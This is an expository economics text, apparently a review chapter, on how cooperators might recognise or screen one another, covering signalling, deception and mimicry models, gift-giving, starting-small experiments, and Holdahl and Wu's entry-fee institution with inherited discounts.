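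These results depend on selfish players thinking only about the current round. A far-sighted selfish player in the parcel game would return goods whenever the group's trust depended on him, and get 3 instead of 1. When the other second mover was a cooperator, he could leave it to her to maintain trust and keep getting 5. He would then always do at least as well as a conditional cooperator, and she would lose her advantage.

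## Can cooperators recognise one another by signals, gifts or small first steps?

In Wang and Wu's model, people pair up by public labels, which become more precise as they watch each other's conduct. Strangers have no such record, but before they trade they can study each other's faces, ask for a sacrifice as proof of good faith, or propose a deal so small that neither has much to lose.

### Reading a face

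A blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar. But where deals depend on trust, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage, as Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. Frank later extended the idea to other emotions in a book reviewed by Collins (2012) in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*. Guilt can stop a person from cheating when she would gain from it, and anger can make her punish a cheat even when she loses by doing so.

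Frank assumed that the outward signs of a conscience are imperfect and that reading them takes effort. Under either assumption, honest and dishonest people can coexist in the same population.

Suppose a cooperator in the simultaneous dilemma can give up 0.6 of her payoff to study possible partners, and is then sure to find another cooperator. She gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If she takes whoever comes along, she averages 3x, where x is the share of cooperators, so studying partners is worthwhile only while x is below 80 per cent. Below that share, cooperators pair off and get 2.4 each, while selfish players meet only one another and get 1. Above it, no cooperator studies partners, and selfish players average 1 + 4x against the cooperators' 3x. The population therefore settles at 80 per cent cooperators. If studying partners reduced her payoff by only 0.15, it would settle at 95 per cent.

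In Güth and Kliemt's trust game, paying to check a partner was not worth the money when almost nobody was trustworthy. Here it is still worthwhile, because a cooperator who spots a cheat can keep looking for a better partner. This result depends on the search costing no more when cooperators are rare.

Now suppose that reading faces is free but unreliable. In the parcel game, 80 per cent of conditional cooperators have an honest look, and so do 20 per cent of selfish players. If first movers send goods only to people with the look, conditional cooperators average 2.6 as second movers and selfish players average 1.8. Receiving goods adds 4 to a selfish player's payoff and 2 to a conditional cooperator's, so conditional cooperators earn more on average if the look is more than (T − P)/(R − P) = 2 times as common among them as among selfish players.

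The sign stops affecting who receives goods once conditional cooperators are common. When they make up more than four ninths of the population, even a person without the look has a better than one in six chance of being one, which is enough for a conditional cooperator with b = 3 to send that person goods. Selfish players without the look then receive goods too, and they do better than the conditional cooperators. The share of cooperators settles at about 44 per cent, provided that it starts above about 8 per cent.

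A selfish player who had the honest look as often as a cooperator would average 4.2 as a second mover, far more than anyone else. Selection therefore favours selfish players who can fake it, and the cooperators' advantage is gone once 40 per cent of selfish players have the look. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, raise this objection to the whole approach. The signals that may give away what someone feels, such as a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes, are also products of evolution. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they write, since animals mimic one another and some people get ahead by misleading others about their feelings. They want a model in which preferences, signals and reactions to signals all evolve. Goodman, who studies human evolution at Cambridge, also thinks that theories in which prosocial preferences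 maintain cooperation need some revision because free riders can mimic cooperators.

### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, take a first step towards such a model. Each person inherits a preference and a level of cunning. Level 1 does not reduce a person's material payoff, but each higher level reduces it more. The reduction could come from the energy a larger brain uses, or from the time a person spends learning to deceive instead of learning something else.

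When two people of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If he succeeds, he sees her preferences and can make her believe anything about what he will do. She then does what is best by her own preferences, given that belief. He can get a conditional cooperator to send goods by convincing her that he will send some too, and then cheat her and gain 5. Someone who prefers to defect whatever happens is safe from this trick. If the deception fails, or the two are of the same level, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

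Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays efficiently, meaning that each pair gains the highest possible total. In the dilemma, this means mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. As in the earlier models with visible types, newcomers who cooperate only among themselves can invade a population of defectors. Arthur Robson described this "secret handshake" in 1990. In Heller and Mohlin's model it works even when deception takes little effort, because newcomers of the same level always recognise one another.

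Whether mutual cooperation is stable depends on how much payoff a player gives up for each successful deception. In a population of level-1 cooperators, a successful deceiver gains T − R = 2 more than an honest player. Suppose that level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and deceives a level-1 partner one time in five, while level 3 lowers it by 0.9 and succeeds half the time. The average loss per successful deception is then 2.5 at level 2 and 1.8 at level 3. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest of these figures the effective cost of deception. Here it is 1.8, less than the gain of 2, so level-3 players can invade. If level 3 lowered the payoff by 1.1, the effective cost would be 2.2 and cooperation would be stable. Everyone would stay at level 1, because higher levels don't benefit players who never deceive.

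If the effective cost is below 2, the dilemma has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might then cycle forever between naive cooperators and a mixture of more and less cunning people who often play inefficiently.

Even where deceit greatly reduces fitness, cooperators must be selective about their partners. Suppose b = 3 and a conditional cooperator can see that her partner will defect half the time. She gets a utility of 3 from either action, so she may cooperate with him. His average payoff would then be 4 and hers 1.5. In the stable population that Heller and Mohlin construct, people cooperate only with partners who are certain to do the same.

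The result also depends heavily on how well people recognise each other's preferences when nobody deceives them. In an extension of the model, each undeceived player recognises the other's preferences only with some probability. If that probability is below 1, mutual cooperation in the dilemma is unstable however burdensome deception is, and no other state is stable either. Making deception more burdensome therefore protects cooperators only if honest people always recognise each other's preferences.

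### What a signal has to cost

If faces are unreliable, a cooperator can try to prove she is one by sacrificing some of her payoff. This signal separates cooperators from selfish players only if selfish players must sacrifice more to send it or gain less from being believed.

In a single exchange of parcels, selfish players gain more materially from being trusted than cooperators do. Being trusted as second mover raises a selfish player's payoff from 1 to 5, but a cooperator's only from 1 to 3. If a signal costs everyone the same, it must cost more than 4 to deter selfish players. A conditional cooperator with b = 3 would pay up to 5, because being trusted raises her utility from 1 to 6. At a cost of 4.5, cooperators would send the signal and selfish players would not, so first movers could safely trust anyone who sent it. But each cooperator would end up with a material payoff of −1.5, compared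 with 1 if she stayed silent, so selection would remove the cooperators.

Some signals are easier for one kind of person to send than for another. In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) explain cooperation as an honest signal of someone's quality as a mate, coalition partner or competitor. For example, a skilled hunter can give away meat more easily than an unskilled one. But such generosity is evidence of ability, and a skilled hunter may still cheat when he gets the chance.

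Hopkins (2014), in *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling*, studies people who differ in altruism instead. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (2021) points out that helping others is a natural signal for such people. Suppose an altruist values other people's gains half as much as her own, so giving away 2 feels to her like losing 1. If the gift attracts a better partner, worth an extra 1.5 to anyone, she will give it and a selfish person will not.

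By material payoff she has still lost 0.5, so the signal alone doesn't help her type to spread. Hopkins adds "mentalizing", the ability to understand what other people are thinking and feeling. Altruists with this ability have a larger advantage over non-altruists if they can also signal their type, even if the signal itself reduces their payoff, as long as signalling brings them better partners. An earlier version, *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling*, adds that mutants who mentalize equally well but aren't altruistic cannot displace them. Mentalizing may matter because a selfish player can send the same signal as an altruist, but partners who understand her motives can still treat her differently.

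When people choose their partners, signalling can become competitive. Barclay (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, suggests that people may compete to be more generous than others because public generosity can bring them more cooperative relationships and more cooperation within those relationships.

A signal can also work because cheats have less to gain from being believed. Someone who plans to cheat once and disappear benefits from a partner's trust only once, while a long-term partner benefits for years. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* describes a model in which only long-term partners send a costly signal to people deciding whether to trust them. The signals make the group better off only if long-term partners are rare enough. When they are common, people would trust strangers without the signals, so sending them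 is a waste.

### Useless gifts and easy exits

Long relationships keep people honest because a cheat loses his partner, but he loses very little if he can find another who knows nothing about him. Suppose that after each month trading has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, and that anyone can leave a partner and start again with a stranger. Among honest traders, someone who cheats a new partner every month can expect to earn 50 in total, compared with 30 for someone who deals fairly with one partner throughout.

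Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show how a custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust. In the example, suppose that nobody will trade with a new partner until each has given the other a present that costs G. The honest trader pays once and the serial cheat pays every month, so honesty is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) − G ≥ (T − G)/(1 − δ), or G ≥ (T − R)/δ,

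which is about 2.2 at δ = 0.9. With presents that cost 2.5, an honest trader expects 27.5 and a serial cheat expects 25. If all traders defected on each other, they would expect only 10.

The gifts work best if they are useless to the receiver. If each gift were worth as much to the receiver as it cost the giver, both sides would get back what they spent, and a cheat could collect a valuable gift from every new victim. Carmichael and Macleod therefore predict that gift goods may have little use value, even to someone who has hardly any of them, though they write that the institution of gift giving is itself useful.

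A custom like this makes honesty profitable for everybody, so it doesn't pick out the people who enjoy cooperating. A selfish trader gives the present, deals fairly and expects the same 27.5 as a conditional cooperator. Selection then favours neither type, as in any repeated game where selfish players have good reason to cooperate.

Making a promise takes less from a player than giving a gift. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models two players who can first agree to a non-binding commitment, which slightly lowers both their payoffs. They then cooperate, defect or leave. If either leaves, both get a payoff between P and R, such as 2 with the standard payoffs. Each player follows a fixed strategy, and more successful strategies spread by imitation.

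Without commitments, the right to leave is known to sustain some cooperation through a cycle. Defectors do well among cooperators, but once defectors are common, leaving is better than staying. Once most people leave, cooperators can return, because they lose nothing with people who leave and get 3 with one another.

Song and Han find that the right to leave makes players slightly more willing to accept a commitment. But cooperation falls almost to zero as soon as the commitment costs anything, and most players leave. They accept because they can leave safely, so a partner's acceptance is poor evidence that he will cooperate. The commitment also doesn't change the profit from cheating. Song and Han then add an institution that rewards people who keep their commitments.

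### Starting small

Some relationships start with low stakes. An employer may give a new team small tasks before large ones, and wary countries may begin with cultural exchanges, then build diplomatic and economic ties, and only later negotiate military treaties. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) gives these examples and cites several theoretical models, including two by Joel Watson, in which starting small is best. In 1996, Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray analysed a related case in which some strangers care only about the present. These people cheat even when little is at stake, so a cautious start exposes them before their partners have much to lose.

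A cheat who thinks ahead is harder to catch, because low stakes also make it cheap to pretend. In the two-round dilemma with reciprocators, let λ be the share of the total stakes that falls in round two. A selfish player who cooperates first gives up T − R in the small round and gains T − P in the large one whenever he meets a reciprocator. If the other selfish players are pretending too, he should join them when the share of reciprocators is at least

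x ≥ (1 − λ)(T − R) / λ(T − P).

With equal stakes, this is one half. If 90 per cent of the stakes are in round two, it is one in eighteen. Cooperation in a very small first round therefore reveals almost nothing about a partner.

Andreoni and Samuelson model people who differ more gradually. Each person has a threshold, which is how likely her partner must be to cooperate before she wants to cooperate herself. A few people cooperate whatever they expect, others always prefer to defect, and the rest are conditional cooperators with thresholds in between. Someone who cooperates in round one probably has a low threshold, so her partner becomes more willing to cooperate in round two. The more there is to gain in round two, the more often people cooperate in round one to give this impression.

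Shifting the stakes towards round two makes people cooperate more in round one, but it also moves money into the round in which they cooperate less. Andreoni and Samuelson expected total payoffs to be highest when the stakes were larger in round two than in round one, but not overwhelmingly larger.

They tested this in 2002 with 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 two-round games, never with the same partner twice. In each round, a player could either take a stake of points for herself or give her partner three times as many. Giving was the cooperative choice, so T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0 times the stake. The stakes for the two rounds always added up to 10 points, split at random between them.

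| Share of stakes in round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | Average total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | no stakes | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 1 | no stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

A pair could earn from 20 to 60 points. The best split of the stakes brought 35 per cent more than the worst, and Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that payoffs were highest when the second stake was one and a half to two times the first. Students cooperated less as they gained experience, but the estimate for the last ten games was similar.

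Much of the early cooperation did not last. Both players cooperated in round one in 232 of the 894 games with something at stake in both rounds. In round two, both cooperated again in only 26 of those 232 games, and both defected in 127.

First-round cooperation rose gradually with the share of the stakes in round two. This counts against the simpler theory in the first model of Kreps and colleagues, in which everyone is either selfish or a tit-for-tat player. If one student in five had been a tit-for-tat player and the rest selfish, the selfish students should all have defected in round one when that share was 0.6 or less and all cooperated when it was 0.7 or more, so cooperation would have jumped from 20 to 100 per cent. The gradual rise suggests that people differ in how much they like cooperating, as Andreoni and Samuelson assume.

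Their theory assumes that multiplying all the payoffs in a single dilemma by the same number does not change how people play it, but students cooperated much more often when the stakes were low. In round two, 38 per cent cooperated when the stake was 1 point and 8 per cent when it was 9. Chakraborty later found something similar with shrinking stakes, and a fixed b would explain both results.

A split that raises total payoffs need not help cooperative preferences to spread. Suppose that 40 per cent of the players in the two-round dilemma are reciprocators and the rest are selfish. The table multiplies the standard payoffs by a different stake in each round, keeps the total at 2, and applies Holdahl and Wu's growth rule:

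| Stakes in rounds one and two | Selfish players in round one | Reciprocator's payoff | Selfish player's payoff | Reciprocators in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 and 0.92 | All defect | 2.95 | 3.73 | 34.6% |
| 1 and 1 | Some cooperate | 3.40 | 4.40 | 34.0% |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | All cooperate | 3.84 | 5.52 | 31.7% |

Starting small makes both selfish players and reciprocators better off, because selfish players cooperate in round one. But reciprocators then enter the larger second round not knowing whom to trust, and their share of the population falls faster. A slightly larger first round slows this decline, because selfish players would give up too much by pretending to be reciprocators. They defect immediately, so reciprocators can defect against them in round two, though both types miss out on most of the gains from cooperating in round one.

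## Can an institution sort cooperators from selfish players by charging for entry?

A signal that costs everyone the same can separate conditional cooperators from selfish players, but only if it costs so much that the cooperators end up with less than if they had stayed silent. Holdahl and Wu study an institution that charges a similar entry fee but gives members' children a discount. Their paper circulated from 2023 and appeared in the *Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics* in March 2026. They find that conditional cooperators can take over a population if the discount is large enough and cooperators enjoy mutual cooperation enough.

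The institution either opens a special zone with an entry fee F or sells a label at that price. People decide whether to pay before they know who will move first. They then play the sequential dilemma once.

Members of the zone meet only each other, and a label has the same effect if people can choose their partners. With b = 3, a conditional cooperator gets a utility of 6 from dealing with another one. With a partner she knows to be selfish, she gets 6 if she moves second but only 1 if she moves first, or 3.5 on average. Two labelled cooperators would therefore leave unlabelled partners for each other. Both the zone and the label raise the index of assortativity σ from 0 to 1, although nobody can see anyone's preferences. Ao and Wu compare screening with assortative matching because both help cooperators by changing whom they meet.

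### Which fees will only cooperators pay?

Suppose everyone expects all the conditional cooperators to enter the zone and all the selfish players to stay out. A member can then safely send goods when she moves first, and she will always receive goods when she moves second. Outside, everybody sends empty boxes. Entry is worth the following to each type:

| Utility before the fee | Conditional cooperator, b = 3 | Selfish player |
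|---|---|---|
| Inside, moving first | R + b = 6 | R = 3 |
| Inside, moving second | R + b = 6 | T = 5 |
| Inside, on average | 6 | 4 |
| Outside | P = 1 | P = 1 |
| Most that entry is worth | 5 | 3 |

The fee separates the types if

(R + T)/2 − P ≤ F ≤ R + b − P,

which here means a fee between 3 and 5. At exactly 3 a selfish player has nothing to gain or lose by entering, and the model assumes that he stays out.

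The lemma in the 2023 preprint gives the lower limit on the fee as T − P, or 4, but its proof gives 3, and the later calculations also use 3. A fee of 4 would be necessary if players knew in advance that they would move second, as in the earlier example of a costly signal. Here a selfish player may also move first, and entry then raises his payoff by only 2.

Cooperators are willing to pay more than selfish players only because of b. In material terms, entry is worth 2 to a cooperator and 3 to a selfish player, so any fee that keeps selfish players out exceeds a cooperator's material gain. A cooperator who pays 3 to enter has a material payoff of 0, compared with 1 if she stays out. She enters anyway because b raises her utility after the fee to 3.

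The institution can set the lowest fee, F = 3, without knowing how large b is. At that fee, a cooperator enters if b is at least (T − R)/2 = 1, and anyone who returns goods for goods already has b above 2. A higher fee would need more care, because at F = 4.5, for example, cooperators with b below 2.5 would stay out.

Whether a cooperator enters the zone also depends on what she expects other cooperators to do. If she expects the zone to be empty, she has no reason to enter. Once the others have entered, she may follow them even though she was better off without the zone. For example, when 60 people in 100 are conditional cooperators and there is no zone, even selfish first movers send goods, and a cooperator's average utility is 4.8. In the zone she gets only 3 after paying a full fee, but if all the other cooperators have entered, she gets 1 by staying outside.

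### When does the institution open the zone?

Holdahl and Wu's institution is short-sighted. In each generation, it opens the zone if this raises the total utility of the people then alive, a total that includes the cooperators' b.

When x is below one third, it always opens the zone. If x is below one sixth (with b = 3), nobody would trade otherwise, so every cooperator who enters adds R + b − P = 5 to the total. Between one sixth and one third, cooperators do send goods when they move first, but they often lose them to selfish partners. The zone then raises average utility by

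x(1 − x)[R + b − (S + T)/2],

or about 0.66 when x is one quarter.

Above one third the decision is harder, because everyone already sends goods first. Whether a pair ends up cooperating depends only on the second mover, so a share x of all exchanges end in mutual cooperation with or without the zone. The zone has two other effects:

| | Without the zone | With the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Total for a pair with a selfish second mover | S + T = 5 | 2P = 2 |
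| Total for a pair with a cooperative second mover | 6 + b or 6 + 2b | 6 + 2b |

A selfish second mover who cheats a stranger leaves the pair with 5 between them, all of it his. In the zone's absence this is unfair but fairly productive. Two selfish players who send each other empty boxes have only 2 between them, so sorting loses 3 for every selfish second mover. On the other side, some cooperative second movers used to deal with selfish first movers, who got no pleasure from the exchange. In the zone both partners enjoy it, which adds b. The average gain per pair is therefore (1 − x)(xb − 3), and the institution opens the zone when

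x > (S + T − 2P)/b = 3/b.

For b = 3, this would require x to be above 1, so the institution never screens when x is one third or more. For b = 6, it screens again once x is above one half. For b of 9 or more, 3/b is at most one third, so the institution screens at every share.

All of this depends on counting b as welfare. An institution that counted only material payoffs would see no benefit from sorting when x was above one third, because sorting would leave the number of mutually cooperative exchanges unchanged and the other exchanges would produce less. However much people enjoyed cooperating, it would open the zone only when x was below one third, as the institution in the model does when b = 3.

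The total also leaves out the fee, which makes sense only if somebody gets the money. Suppose that b = 6, x is 60 per cent and every member pays 3. The figures are average utilities:

| | Cooperator | Selfish player | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zone | 7.2 | 3.4 | 5.68 |
| Zone, before the fee | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Zone, after the fee | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Zone, with the revenue shared equally | 7.8 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

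Holdahl and Wu's institution compares 5.68 with 5.8 and opens the zone. If it shares the revenue among the whole population, cooperators gain. But if the fee is instead something useless, such as weeks of work done only to earn the label, cooperators and selfish players are both worse off than with no zone.

### What happens over several generations?

The zone can raise utility in the present, but selection depends on material payoffs, and members who pay the full fee end up with lower material payoffs than outsiders. Holdahl and Wu therefore let membership pass down in families. A member's child pays only (1 − h)F, so if the full fee F is 3 and h is one half, the child pays 1.5.

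There are other ways to read h. It could be the chance that a child inherits membership outright, with the remaining children paying in full. Or a family might pay an initiation fee once and smaller dues in each later generation, in which case h is the initiation fee's share of the total. A cooperator's average material payoff is the same in each case:

R − (1 − h)F = 3h, when F = 3.

Outsiders get 1, so cooperators gain share in a generation with screening if 3h is above 1. In general the condition at the lowest fee is

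h > (T − R)/(T + R − 2P) = 1/3.

A higher fee makes this harder. Cooperators need an h above one half at F = 4 and above three fifths at F = 5. An institution that wants cooperators to spread should therefore charge only the minimum needed to keep selfish players out, which is the fee the model assumes.

A large enough discount helps only while the zone is open. There are three patterns for how often it is open, depending on b. The table shows how the share of conditional cooperators changes over the generations when h = 1/2. With this h, cooperators get 1.5 and selfish players get 1 in every generation in which the institution screens. In the other generations, each type gets the payoff it would get without an institution.

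| Generation | b = 3, from 60% | b = 6, from 40% | b = 6, from 60% | b = 12, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 69% | 14% |
| 2 | 42% | 40% | 77% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 31% | 84% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 88% | 36% |
| 5 | 33% | 32% | 92% | 46% |
| 6 | 25% | 41% | 94% | 56% |

With b = 3, the institution keeps the zone closed while cooperators are common, and selfish players gain on them. It opens the zone only when the cooperators' share falls below one third. The cooperators then recover, the institution closes the zone, and they lose ground again. Their share hovers around one third while this cycle continues. Without the institution, it would have fallen to 15 per cent. In a population that started with 10 per cent cooperators, their share would also rise to around one third instead of staying at 10 per cent.

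With b = 6, the outcome depends on the cooperators' starting share, x. If x starts above one half, the institution screens in every generation and cooperators eventually take over. If it starts below one half, it again hovers around one third, because the institution closes the zone whenever x is between one third and one half.

With b = 12, cooperators take over from any starting point. In the example, they pass 50 per cent in the sixth generation and 99 per cent in the seventeenth. Without an institution, a larger b only made cooperators trust too many people and lose more, but here it leads the institution to keep sorting them from the people who would cheat them.

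Cooperators can gain share while their material payoff falls. When x is 60 per cent, they average 2.4 without the zone and 1.5 with it. The selfish players' average falls further, from 3.4 to 1, because they no longer have anyone to cheat. A successful zone can therefore leave both types materially worse off than before. At h = 1/2 this remains true even when selfish players have almost disappeared, because members still pay for entry and get 1.5.

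The gap between one third and one half at b = 6 arises partly because the institution is short-sighted. With x at 40 per cent, opening the zone would lower average utility from 4.38 to 4.2 in that generation. But it would raise the share of cooperators to 50 per cent in the next, and the institution could then keep the zone open without further loss. An institution that gave even moderate weight to later generations would accept the initial loss, since average utility approaches 9 as cooperators take over.

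A very large discount can carry the population across the gap without foresight. Holdahl and Wu say the cooperators' share oscillates if it starts below one half, which is true for h = 1/2. But at h = 0.9, cooperators get 2.7 when the zone is open, so a share of 30 per cent rises to 54 per cent in a single generation, and the institution has reason to keep the zone open from then on.

#### When the discount is too small

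If h is below one third, cooperators lose share in every generation, with or without screening, so they vanish in the long run whatever b is. But with no institution, they stop declining once nobody sends goods first.

Suppose h is one fifth in the population that would have settled at 15 per cent. The institution opens the zone because doing so raises average utility from 1 to 1.75. Cooperators enjoy trading with each other, but their material payoff after the fee is 0.6, and five generations later their share is just over 1 per cent. The zone raises average utility in each generation, but opening it repeatedly nearly eliminates the cooperators who make that gain possible.

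When h is exactly 1/3 and the institution screens, the types do equally well, so the population's mix of types stays the same at any mix where the zone is open.

#### Does it matter what happens to the fee?

Because the welfare total leaves out the fee, the takeovers at b = 6 and b = 12 depend on the revenue being useful to someone. Sharing the revenue equally among everyone would preserve the takeovers. Each type would gain the same amount, so cooperators would stay ahead by 0.5 at h = 1/2, though their share would rise more slowly. Sharing it only among members would stop the fee from sorting players, because a selfish player who joined would get his money back too.

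Holdahl and Wu do not work out the case in which the fee is pure waste, but the result follows from the same formulas. At h = 1/2, members lose an average of 1.5 each. After subtracting this loss, sorting brings no net gain when x is above one third, even at b = 12. The institution would still open the zone below one third, so x would end up hovering around that level in all three cases. More generally, the benefit of sorting disappears as selfish players become rare, but members still pay the fee. Unless h is 1, an institution that counted a wasteful fee as a loss would therefore close the zone before cooperators took over completely.

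### Where does the first discount come from?

The long-run calculation gives cooperators the discount in every generation in which the institution screens. But the founders of a zone have no parents inside. If they pay the full fee, they end up with

R − F = P − (T − R)/2 = 0,

and under the growth rule a type with a payoff of 0 leaves no descendants at all. The zone would be empty by the time anybody could inherit a place in it.

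That extreme result comes from the choice of numbers. If everyone also earned 2 from other work, founders would get 2 and selfish players 3. The cooperators would lose ground for one generation, then start to regain it, earning 3.5 to the outsiders' 3 at h = 1/2. They would need three generations of discounts to make up what they had lost by founding the zone. An institution could prevent this loss by giving the founders a discount, but selfish players would take it too, because the institution could not tell which applicants were cooperators.

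The same difficulty returns whenever the zone reopens. At b = 3 in the table, the zone is open in generation 4, closed in generation 5 and open again in generation 6. Cooperators entering in generation 6 have parents who had no zone to join, so they qualify for a discount only if a family's membership survives while the zone is closed. Otherwise they pay as founders again, which sets cooperators back at each reopening.

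### What if a member has a selfish child?

The discount is meant for cooperators, but the institution gives it to members' children. These groups are the same only if children always share their parents' type. The model assumes that they do, so conditional cooperators have conditionally cooperative children and selfish players have selfish ones. The test below, which is not part of Holdahl and Wu's analysis, shows what happens if a member has one selfish child.

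He can enter for 3(1 − h) like any other member's child. Among cooperators he averages 4 before the fee, so his payoff and that of a cooperative child are as follows:

| | Cooperative child | Selfish child |
|---|---|---|
| Enters at the children's price | 3h | 1 + 3h |
| The same with h = 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Enters at the full price of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays outside | 1 | 1 |

The selfish child enters for any discount above zero and gets (T − R)/2 = 1 more than the cooperators around him. If h is instead the chance of inheriting membership, the averages are the same. He inherits with probability h and gets 4, and otherwise stays outside and gets 1.

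Selfishness can spread quickly among the members. Suppose one member in a hundred is selfish in the first generation, h is one half, and all children from then on share their parents' type. The selfish share grows to 2 per cent after one generation, 5 per cent after three, 12 per cent after five and 47 per cent after eight. By then the cooperators inside have a material payoff of about 0.8, less than the outsiders' 1. A lower rate of selfish births would delay this decline but not prevent it, because a selfish member does better than a cooperative one however rare selfish members are.

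No entry price can keep selfish children out and still let cooperators do better than outsiders. Like other selfish players, selfish children stay out only if the price is at least 3. The institution cannot tell the children apart, so cooperators would have to pay 3 as well. That would leave them with P − (T − R)/2 = 0, the same as the founders got, while outsiders would get 1.

This is the imitation argument from the game without an institution. In the zone, types are still hidden and anyone willing to pay can meet the cooperators, but only cooperators get the discount, because only they have parents inside. Once a selfish player also has parents inside, he pays the same price as the cooperators and does better than they do. Ao and Wu use the same reasoning to show that selfish players never do worse than conditional cooperators in their model of AI agents.

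#### Selfish families can also buy their way in

Even if every child is exactly like its parents, the zone has a second weakness. At the lowest fee, a selfish founder pays 3 and gets 4, leaving him with the same 1 he would have had outside. If he enters, his selfish children can enter at the discount and get 1 + 3h. In the model, this doesn't affect his choice, because people act only on their own utility from a single exchange. But a selfish parent who cared at all about his children's income would strictly prefer to pay.

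A higher fee would deter him, but it would also hurt cooperators. Suppose he values his child's payoff as highly as his own and does not look beyond the next generation. With h = 1/2, the fee has to be 4 to keep him out, because he would then lose 1 by entering, which cancels his child's gain of 1. But a cooperative child would have to pay 2, leaving a payoff of 1, the same as an outsider's. The discount would therefore no longer be large enough for cooperators to spread.

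#### How closely do children resemble their parents?

The result is most plausible if families pass on membership and almost always pass on their values too. In Bisin, Topa and Verdier's model, by contrast, some children copy a random member of society instead of their parents. If most people are selfish, many of these children will be selfish too, even though their parents are in the zone.

The discount is also hard to maintain if adults acquire preferences by imitating each other. Someone who adopts a successful cooperator's values is not her heir, so he must pay the full fee, while a member's son who starts imitating a successful cheat keeps his place in the zone. The faster people change their values, the less a parent's membership indicates about a child's preferences.

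The institution could instead monitor how members behave and refuse the discount to the children of anyone it caught cheating. A selfish child of cooperators would still gain from his own place in the zone, but his descendants would have to pay in full and would stay outside. This requires the institution to observe and punish conduct, which an entry fee alone does not.

### Would the zone work for longer relationships?

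Members of Holdahl and Wu's zone play once, so the paper doesn't address what happens when they play the same partner many times. Extending their calculation to a known number of rounds, n, gives part of the answer. Suppose each member pays once and keeps the same partner for all n rounds, and a coin toss decides who moves first in each round.

Selfish outsiders know when their dealings will end, so by backward reasoning they send empty boxes throughout and get n in total. Cooperative members get 3n. A selfish entrant can do no better than to behave like them until the last round and cheat then if he moves second, for an average total of 3n + 1. This changes the fee and the necessary discount:

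| | One round | Ten rounds | n rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fee that keeps selfish players out | 3 | 21 | 2n + 1 |
| Most that a cooperator with b = 3 will pay | 5 | 50 | 5n |
| Cooperator's material payoff after the full fee | 0 | 9 | n − 1 |
| Outsider's material payoff | 1 | 10 | n |
| Discount h must exceed | 1/3 | 1/21 | 1/(2n + 1) |

When the game lasts ten rounds, a discount of just 5 per cent on their children's fee is enough for cooperators to gain on outsiders. The fee is much larger in this longer game, but so is the benefit of reliable partners, and a selfish entrant can still cheat profitably only once. Founders are also less of a problem. They pay the full fee, but their payoff is 9 against the outsiders' 10, so they can easily survive for one generation.

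Repetition slows the spread of selfish players inside the zone but doesn't stop it. A selfish child gets 1 more than a cooperative child, whatever n is. With ten rounds and h = 1/2, the selfish child gets 20.5 and the cooperative child 19.5. A small selfish minority inside the zone would at first take about 14 generations to double relative to the cooperators, compared with less than two in the one-round game.

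The fee gives members no incentive to cooperate in the last round, because they lose it however they behave. *Refundable Deposits* considers a refundable payment instead, for finitely repeated games.

If nobody knows which round is the last, selfish players can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability δ is at least one half. If they already do so outside the zone, everyone there gets 3 a round, and cooperators gain nothing by paying to enter.

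But outsiders may also be stuck in the equilibrium in which everyone sends empty boxes. A zone could then give people a place where they expect goods. It could admit selfish players, since they would deal honestly there for fear of losing their partners. The fee, like the presents in Carmichael and Macleod's model, would only need to be large enough to stop a cheat from leaving and paying to start again with a new partner. Both types would pay it and do equally well, so the zone would produce cooperation without making the cooperative preference more common.

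## Do costly entry requirements sort people in practice?

Religious groups and communes have long asked newcomers for sacrifices. Some make their members wear distinctive clothes or give up things that everyone around them enjoys. Iannaccone (1992) argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* that such demands can make a group of perfectly rational people better off, even though they bring in no money and look like pure waste.

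### What a ban does that a fee cannot

Iannaccone treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and which benefits each of them more as the others take part more. Everyone would like to join without contributing, but if all the members did that, the group would soon not be worth joining. Carvalho describes two ways in which burdensome rules help. The first is screening, in which the rules make membership too unpleasant for people who don't intend to contribute. The second is substitution, in which the rules make life outside the group less rewarding, so members put more into the group.

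Suppose that four members each have ten free hours a week. An hour that a member keeps for himself is worth 1 to him, and an hour that he gives to the group is worth 0.4 to each of the four. He therefore loses 0.6 by giving an hour, so a selfish member gives none. If the group bans enough ordinary pleasures to reduce the value of an hour he keeps to 0.6, he loses only 0.2 by giving it, which a person who mildly enjoys helping may accept. If further bans reduced that value below 0.4, even a selfish member would give all his time.

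An entry fee has no such effect, because a member has already paid it when he decides how to behave. A fee also takes the same amount from everyone, whereas a ban mostly hurts people who keep their time for themselves. A member who gives seven of his ten hours loses 0.4 on each of the three he keeps, or 1.2 in all, while a free rider who keeps all ten loses 4.

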